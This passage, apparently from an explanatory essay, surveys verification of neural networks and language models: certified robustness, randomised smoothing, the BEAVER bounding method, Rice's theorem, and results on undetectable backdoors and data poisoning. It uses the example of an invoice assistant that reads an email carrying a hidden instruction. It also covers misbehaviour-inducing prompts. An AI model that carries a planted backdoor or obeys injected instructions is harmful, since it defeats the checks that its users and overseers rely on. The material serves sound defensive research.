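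Verifiers usually work with the numbers that represent the text instead, and let each number vary within a small range. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does this for the whole of GPT-2, which has 12 blocks and 124 million weights, and checks whether the most likely next token stays the same. GPT-2 is much larger than the language models most verifiers can handle, but the guarantee is weaker than it sounds.

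First, the method multiplies its bounds by a safety factor. At a factor of 1.5, some of its results were unsound. At 2.0, the researchers found no unsound results in 450 checks, but the share of inputs certified at their headline setting fell from 54% to 40%. Choosing a factor because the errors stopped appearing in tests gives evidence that the results are sound, but does not prove it. The 450 checks used only 150 different inputs, and a method that failed on 2% of inputs would still have about a 5% chance of passing on all 150.

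Second, the main result used a radius of 0.002. A box that small around the numbers that represent a sentence probably contains no other sentence, so the result covers points that an attacker couldn't reach by typing.

The boxes in the safeNLP benchmark are more useful. Each is the smallest box that contains a set of generated variants of one sentence, including typing errors, changed words and paraphrases. One of the benchmark's two datasets contains ways to ask a chatbot whether it is a robot, and the other contains medical questions. The verifier checks whether a small network gives every point in the box the same label.

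The best tools answered each of the 1,080 questions within 20 seconds, but 662 of the answers were counterexamples, some of which may not match any real sentence. The proofs also leave out the much larger language model that turns sentences into numbers, and a new paraphrase could fall outside the box that a proof covers.

### Training a network so that it can be verified

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify instead of waiting for better verifiers. Certified training calculates bounds on the network's output during training and penalises the network when those bounds allow a wrong label. This pushes the weights towards values for which the bounds are tight. Training alone guarantees nothing, so a verifier still has to check each input afterwards.

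Ladner and colleagues report results for image classifiers trained this way. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and the verifier proves robust.

| Images, ε and network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Verifier ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
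| CIFAR-10, 8/255, standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255, standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Protecting against larger changes greatly reduces accuracy. At 8/255 the network mislabels more than four in ten ordinary images, even though CIFAR-10 has only ten categories. The wide network may be no less robust than the standard one, despite its lower certified accuracy. The verifier had about 17 minutes per image and ran out of time on more than twice as many images for the wide network. If all the unsettled images were robust, the wide network would score about 75% and the standard one about 73%.

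### Guarantees by voting

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the weights altogether. It adds random noise to an input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved how far the input can then change before the answer does. Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the winning answer appears with probability at least p, where p is above one half. The answer stays the same for any change to the input of length less than

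R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.9, R is about 0.64. Length here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

The method works on networks of any size because it only has to run them. Cohen and colleagues used it on ImageNet, a collection of full-sized photographs, and certified 49% of test images against changes of length up to 0.5. A change of that length could shift one pixel value by half its range, or all 150,528 values in an image by about a third of one brightness step each.

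The guarantee applies to the vote and not to the network alone, so a company has to deploy the vote and run the network thousands of times for each input. It is also statistical, because the method has to estimate p from samples, with a small chance of error. Bensalem and colleagues argued in 2023 that statistical guarantees were the realistic aim for safety-critical systems, since exhaustive methods were unlikely to scale to modern networks. Research on large language models has mostly pursued statistical guarantees too. According to Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, the guarantees at that scale cover a filter around the model, a distribution of prompts or a record of actions, but not the worst-case behaviour of the network itself.

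### Proofs from understanding the weights

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find the algorithm that a network's weights implement. Jason Gross and colleagues showed in 2024 that such an explanation can shorten a proof. They trained small transformers to return the largest number in a short list, and proved lower bounds on their accuracy.

The simplest way to prove this is to run the model on every possible list. Lists of four numbers, each with 64 possible values, require about 17 million runs, and each extra number multiplies that by 64. Someone who knows that the model works by giving most of its attention to the largest number can instead check that this pattern holds and bound the error from everything else. Unlike local robustness, the result covers all possible inputs and concerns whether the answers are correct.

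Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the model, and that a more accurate explanation gave a better bound. The main obstacle was the part of the weights that no explanation covered. It behaved like small random errors, and a proof has to assume that they all push in the worst direction at once. These errors would probably accumulate in a model with many layers. Nobody has a complete explanation of a model that can run an agent.

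### Small networks worth verifying

Verification is most useful when a network has few inputs, each with a clear meaning, and people can write the requirement in terms of those inputs. Each ACAS Xu network, for example, takes five numbers that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, and recommends whether and how to turn. With only five inputs, a proof can cover a whole type of encounter instead of tiny changes to one example. Networks that control simple machines are similar. In one competition benchmark, cersyve, the networks have two to six inputs, and the task is to determine whether safety conditions hold across the machine's entire range of states. Three tools settled all 12 of the benchmark's questions, with six proofs and six counterexamples.

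The invoice company could use such a component too. Suppose a small network gives each payment a fraud score based on five numbers, including the amount and the age of the supplier's account, and the harness sends high-scoring payments to a manager. The company might want every payment above £5,000 to a week-old account to get a high score. A verifier could prove that the network does this, but one line of code in the harness could send all such payments to the manager without any proof about the network.

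A proof is more useful for a requirement that ordinary code can't easily enforce, such as that the score never falls when the amount rises and everything else stays the same. Otherwise a thief might avoid review by asking for more money. Networks don't reliably learn this kind of consistency from data. On a competition benchmark that tested it with the ACAS Xu networks, four tools found counterexamples for all 50 questions. If the fraud network failed in the same way, the company could retrain it and check again. Even a successful proof would not show that the score detects fraud well, so the company would still have to test it on real payments.

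## Bounds on a language model's output, and what cannot be decided

The language model inside the invoice assistant is far too large for proofs that cover a whole region of inputs. A verifier can still determine how likely the model is to respond to one fixed prompt with a reply that passes a fixed test.

The answer is a probability because the model can give different replies to the same prompt. At every step it assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the surrounding software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Adding up these products for every reply that passes the test would give the exact answer, but there are far too many replies to list.

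*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier that examines the most probable replies first and tracks how much probability it hasn't examined yet.

### Bounding the replies to one prompt

Suppose the assistant's model can write only two-word replies, and its prompt contains the email with the hidden instruction. The test is a short program that fails any reply containing "account" or "stranger". BEAVER runs the model once and finds that the probability of the first word being "Pay" is 0.6, "Update" 0.2 and "Ask" 0.2.

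BEAVER then extends the most probable unfinished reply, "Pay", and finds that "supplier" always follows. "Pay supplier" is a complete reply with probability 0.6, and it passes the test. Next, BEAVER extends "Update" and "Ask". Each has two equally likely endings, which gives four complete replies with probability 0.1 each. BEAVER tests these one at a time.

| After testing | Passed | Failed | Unresolved | Chance of passing |
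|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| "Pay supplier" | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 to 1 |
| "Update account" | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 to 0.9 |
| "Update reference" and "Ask manager" | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| "Ask stranger" | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | Exactly 0.8 |

The lower bound is the total probability of the replies that have passed, and the upper bound is 1 minus the total for those that have failed. In the third row, the unresolved 0.3 could all fail or all pass, so the true value is between 0.6 and 0.9. In the end, 0.2 of it passes and 0.1 fails, so the true value is exactly 0.8. The bounds are sound at every stage, so the user can stop at any time.

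With a real model, BEAVER usually has to stop early, because the model chooses among as many as 150,000 tokens at each step. BEAVER stops when no unresolved reply, finished or unfinished, has a probability above a chosen tolerance, or when it has run the model a fixed number of times. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no verifier that extends one reply at a time can reach the tolerance in fewer runs. Adding a token never makes a reply more probable, so every such verifier has to extend all the unfinished replies above the tolerance, and BEAVER extends only those.

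Even with a small tolerance, the bounds can be far apart, because the probabilities of many unlikely replies can add up. In a coding test with a 4-billion-parameter model, a tolerance of 0.001 left an average gap of 0.25 between the bounds. Reducing the tolerance to 0.0001 narrowed the gap to 0.15 but took about five times as many model runs.

### What BEAVER certified

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with between 4 and 70 billion parameters, using 300 prompts for each of three tasks:

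- In the privacy task, a reply fails if it contains an email address from a leaked collection of Enron emails.
- In the coding task, the model continues a piece of C or C++ code, and the reply fails if it matches a rule for insecure code.
- In the toxicity task, the model continues a sentence, and the reply fails if a classifier rates it as toxic.

Replies could be up to 16 tokens long in the privacy task and 32 in the others. BEAVER could run the model up to 500 times per prompt in the privacy task and 2,500 times in the others. It certified a prompt as risky if the chance of passing was provably below 90%, and as safe if the chance was provably at least 90%. It couldn't settle the remaining prompts. The table gives the number of risky prompts, then the number of safe ones.

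| Model | Privacy | Insecure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 | 103 / 54 | 54 / 142 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 | 117 / 59 | 281 / 1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 | 120 / 19 | 262 / 0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 | 97 / 57 | 93 / 74 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 | 155 / 25 | 279 / 1 |

BEAVER certified 43% of the privacy results as safe, but only 14% of the coding results and 15% of the toxicity results. It left 46% of the coding results undecided. The high number of risky prompts isn't evidence of how these models behave in ordinary use, because every prompt included instructions meant to make the model misbehave.

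For comparison, the researchers built a verifier that draws complete replies at random and adds the probability of each new one to the same kind of bounds. With the same budget, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts on toxicity, but only 1.2 times as many on coding and about the same number on privacy. Random drawing is wasteful because it generates a whole reply each time, even if it has drawn that reply before. On privacy, the random verifier needed 13 times as many model runs as BEAVER to reach the same results.

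A "safe" prompt can still fail one time in ten, so an assistant that received 40 such prompts a day could fail on four of them. The certificate also depends on the test, because BEAVER counts a reply as a pass if the toxicity classifier misses an insult.

The results also apply only to the model's raw probabilities, but companies often use settings that favour likelier tokens. When Wadhwa and colleagues verified Qwen3-4B on the coding task with settings that always select the most probable token, the number of safe prompts rose from 53 to 215. A company should therefore verify the settings it uses. This requires access to the model's token probabilities, which rules out many commercial models.

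### Why one prompt isn't enough

If the supplier's next email differs by one word, the model receives a different prompt and any of its probabilities may change, so the old certificate gives no information about the new prompt.

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that text can also change the result. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 pieces of reasoning for each of ten coding prompts and bounded the answers that followed each piece. With one model based on DeepSeek-R1, nine of the ten prompts were risky after some pieces of reasoning and safe after others. An agent's transcript also contains tool results, some of which strangers may have written.

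Small chances of failure also add up over a long task. Suppose every reply in a 20-step task has at least a 90% chance of passing, whatever came before it. The guarantee for the whole task is only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A 99% guarantee for the task would need about 99.95% at each step, for every transcript the agent could have produced by then. A test that reads one reply at a time also can't detect harm that comes from a combination of individually acceptable replies.

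### Proving that rare harm is possible

A well-trained model may give a harmful reply so rarely that random sampling never finds one. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search for such replies deliberately in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*. They compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless examples, then use the difference to guide the search towards harmful text. Even if the guidance is poor, the result is sound, because the total probability of the harmful replies found can't exceed the true probability of harm.

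In one test, Llama 3.2 3B was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, and a reply counted as harmful if it named any of three chemicals. Random sampling with a budget of 1,000 tokens found no harmful replies, so the standard 95% confidence interval for the probability of a harmful reply was 0 to 5.2%. The guided search proved that this probability was at least 4 in 10 million. The upper bound is still more than 100,000 times the lower bound.

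Nazeri and colleagues' method gives only a lower bound on the probability of harm, so it can show that a model is unsafe on a prompt but never that it is safe. BEAVER gives both a lower and an upper bound. Wadhwa and colleagues compared BEAVER with their own version of Nazeri and colleagues' method, using 50 prompts per task. In four tests, BEAVER certified between 8 and 47 prompts as risky, while the other method certified between 6 and 20. But a prompt counted as risky only if more than 10% of replies failed, and Nazeri and colleagues designed their method for much rarer failures.

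### Certificates for a range of prompts

A company can bound the share of prompts that are risky by checking a random sample. If it draws 300 prompts independently and none is risky, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of prompts from the same source are risky.

Wadhwa and colleagues combined this approach with BEAVER. They found, with 95% confidence, that for each model at least 42% of the prompts in their privacy collection were risky. On toxicity, the minimum share of risky prompts ranged from 14% for Qwen3-4B to 90% for Gemma-3-12B. The top of each interval can't be used to show safety, because it counts unsettled prompts as not risky. A certificate of safety has to count the prompts that BEAVER proved safe. For Qwen3-4B on toxicity, BEAVER proved 142 of 300 prompts safe, so the company could be confident only that at least about 42% of prompts were safe.

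An attacker breaks the assumption behind such a certificate by choosing prompts that the company's random draw would rarely or never produce. Let B be the set of risky prompts, D the distribution that the company sampled and A the distribution that the attacker uses. Then

Pr_A(B) ≤ Pr_D(B) + d(A, D),

where d(A, D) is the largest difference between the probabilities that A and D give to any set of prompts. If ordinary customers write the prompts and their habits change slightly, d is small and the certificate remains useful. But an attacker who finds one risky prompt can send it every time. Then d is close to 1, and a certificate that fewer than 1% of prompts are risky no longer limits the attacker's success rate.

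Including attacks in the sample helps only against similar attacks. All the privacy prompts used variations on a single false pretext, and the prompts for the other two tasks used nine or ten, so a new pretext would fall outside the collection.

Evidence of danger is more reliable here than evidence of safety. If 42% of the prompts in a collection are risky, an attacker can choose from those prompts, so a company can rely on a finding of danger even when it expects attacks.

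### What Rice's theorem rules out

A verifier has to reason about the whole system to cover every prompt an attacker might choose, and some theorems limit what such reasoning can achieve. The best known is Rice's theorem (1953), which concerns properties of what a program does, such as "it never pays an unlisted account", rather than of its code. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

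The proof is short. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program ever pays an unlisted account. Take any program M and any input w, and write a new program that does two things:

1. It simulates M on w, without making any payments.
2. If the simulation finishes, it pays an unlisted account.

The new program breaks the rule exactly when M finishes on w. The checker could therefore determine whether any program finishes on any input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the general version of this argument.

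The theorem rules out a checker that works on every program, always answers and is never wrong. Sound verifiers such as Dafny sometimes give no answer, so the theorem doesn't rule them out. It also doesn't show that any particular program is impossible to verify.

### Finite, but too large to enumerate

Rice's theorem does not apply to a language model on its own. The model's weights are fixed and its prompts have a maximum length, so it does a limited amount of arithmetic for each token and always finishes. The number of possible prompts is also finite, so a computer could in principle try them all.

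In practice, a verifier couldn't try every prompt. GPT-2's vocabulary gives about 10⁹⁴ different prompts of 20 tokens, whereas the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a sound verifier that can only run the model must, in the worst case, try a number of prompts proportional to the total. Any prompt it skips could be the one that causes harm. This limit doesn't apply to a verifier that reads the weights, because it can rule out many prompts at once.

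Agarwal and colleagues propose replacing the model with a weighted automaton, a finite state machine with a number attached to each move. Computer scientists already know how to analyse such machines. So far the translation is approximate and covers only one-layer transformers. Its basic form also requires running the model on every pair of short texts. With GPT-2's vocabulary and texts of up to two tokens, that is about 6 × 10¹⁸ runs.

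Rice's theorem would apply to the agent as a whole if it had a shell and unlimited storage, because it could then write and run any program. Real computers have limited storage, but one gigabyte has 2^8,000,000,000 possible states, which is far too many to check one by one. This is another reason to give the invoice assistant a narrow payment tool instead of a shell.

### Does complexity prevent verification?

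Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues that for any given verifier, some safe behaviour is too complex to certify. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because very few such lists can be printed by a program much shorter than the list.

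Let P(x) mean that the record x of an agent's action complies with a policy. Hasan proves that for any sound verifier of a certain general kind, there is some size beyond which it can't prove any statement of the form

P(x) and K(x) > n.

Suppose the verifier could prove that some string has a complexity of more than 1,000,000 bits. A short program could then go through all possible proofs in order until it found a proof of such a statement, and output the string that statement is about. If the program were 10,000 bits long, that string would have a complexity of at most 10,000 bits. But the verifier has proved that its complexity is more than a million bits, and a sound verifier can't prove something false.

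Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all the compliant records above any given complexity doesn't follow when a program can check the policy directly. The theorem is about proving both that a record complies, P(x), and that its complexity exceeds n, K(x) > n. The obstacle is the second part, which Gregory Chaitin had already shown in 1974 can't be proved for large n. If the policy is "pay no more than £10,000", the harness can check the amount in a payment record that also contains a million random bits, without having to prove that the bits are random.

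Hasan recommends that each action carry its own proof of compliance. This is reasonable but doesn't fit the conclusion very well. If the verifier couldn't prove that a complex record complied, it couldn't accept an attached proof of the same fact. For real agents, the theorem is therefore not a reason to expect trouble with long or complicated transcripts. The difficult policies are those that no program can check, such as a ban on misleading people.

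### Backdoors that testing can't find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a bank that hires a dishonest firm to train a classifier for approving or rejecting loans. The firm adds a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes the classifier's answer when an input contains a secret signal. It can then sell customers advice on how to alter the last digits of the amount they request so that the bank approves the loan.

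They show that a supplier can plant a backdoor in any classifier by using digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered classifier behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature. If nobody can forge the signature, a tester who has limited computing power and can't look inside the classifier can't feasibly find even one input on which the original and altered versions differ.

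A stronger result covers testers who can see all the weights and the training data, but only for two simple kinds of model. One uses random Fourier features, and the other is a ReLU network with one hidden layer. The supplier trains the model properly but secretly chooses the numbers that are supposed to be random. Under standard assumptions about hard mathematical problems, no efficient test can distinguish this model from one built with truly random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues don't prove this for transformers.

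This also limits proofs of robustness. Suppose honest training produces a robust network, and no efficient test can distinguish it from a backdoored version in which every ordinary input has an adversarial input nearby. A sound verifier can't certify the backdoored network as robust. If the verifier is also efficient, it must nearly always fail to certify the honest network too, because otherwise its results could be used to tell the two apart. It is therefore useless for networks trained this way.

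*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a result more hopeful for defenders when the attacker can only tamper with training data. Such an attacker labels some training examples according to a secret rule, and the model learns to misbehave whenever the rule applies. A defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the training and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't install it by poisoning the data.

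Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters supported this. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the secret rule was easy, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard. The defender needs access to the model and examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and those examples may not be available until after an attack. The result also doesn't cover a supplier who tampers with the weights or with the random numbers used in training. Kaneko cites a 2024 method for writing a hidden key directly into a model's weights.

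The invoice company therefore can't rule out a backdoor in an untrusted supplier's model by testing it. A particular reference number on an invoice might trigger the backdoor, and BEAVER wouldn't detect it unless someone happened to include that number in a prompt. The proof about the harness still holds, so a backdoored model couldn't pay an unlisted account or exceed the daily limit.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the supplier could also prove that it ran an agreed training method with properly random numbers. They warn that this takes much more computation than ordinary training and doesn't help a customer who relies on the supplier to choose the method. They also show that the signature backdoor can survive a little further training by the customer.

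### Programs built to be checked

Yampolskiy (2020) draws much broader conclusions from results like these. In *On Controllability of AI*, he argues that people can't fully control advanced AI, and that partial safety isn't enough when human extinction is possible. He deliberately analyses the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and accepts that current tools can verify a fixed program that plays tic-tac-toe. His argument is a reason not to count on proofs about future systems, but it has little bearing on a payment harness whose code stays the same until a programmer changes it.

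Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs, but engineers can write a program so that the proof they want is possible, and reject any version for which it fails. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) make this point about AI in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned, meaning that its outputs satisfy some chosen standard, but argue that people could build an unlimited number of provably aligned systems by combining operations already proved to be aligned.

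They want such systems to be guaranteed to stop, which is easy to arrange for an agent. If the harness ends every model run and tool call after one minute and allows at most 50 of each, the agent will stop within about 100 minutes whatever the model writes. We can know this without solving the halting problem for arbitrary programs.

Combining safe parts doesn't always give a safe whole, so the designer needs a property that still holds when the parts are combined. Noninterference, which Garby and colleagues proved for RANDORI's language, is one such property. A company that uses the language gets this guarantee without analysing each new program.

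Melo and colleagues' approach is much harder to apply to the language model itself. Nobody has proved that the operations the model performs with its learned weights are aligned, or defined good judgement about invoices precisely enough to attempt a proof.
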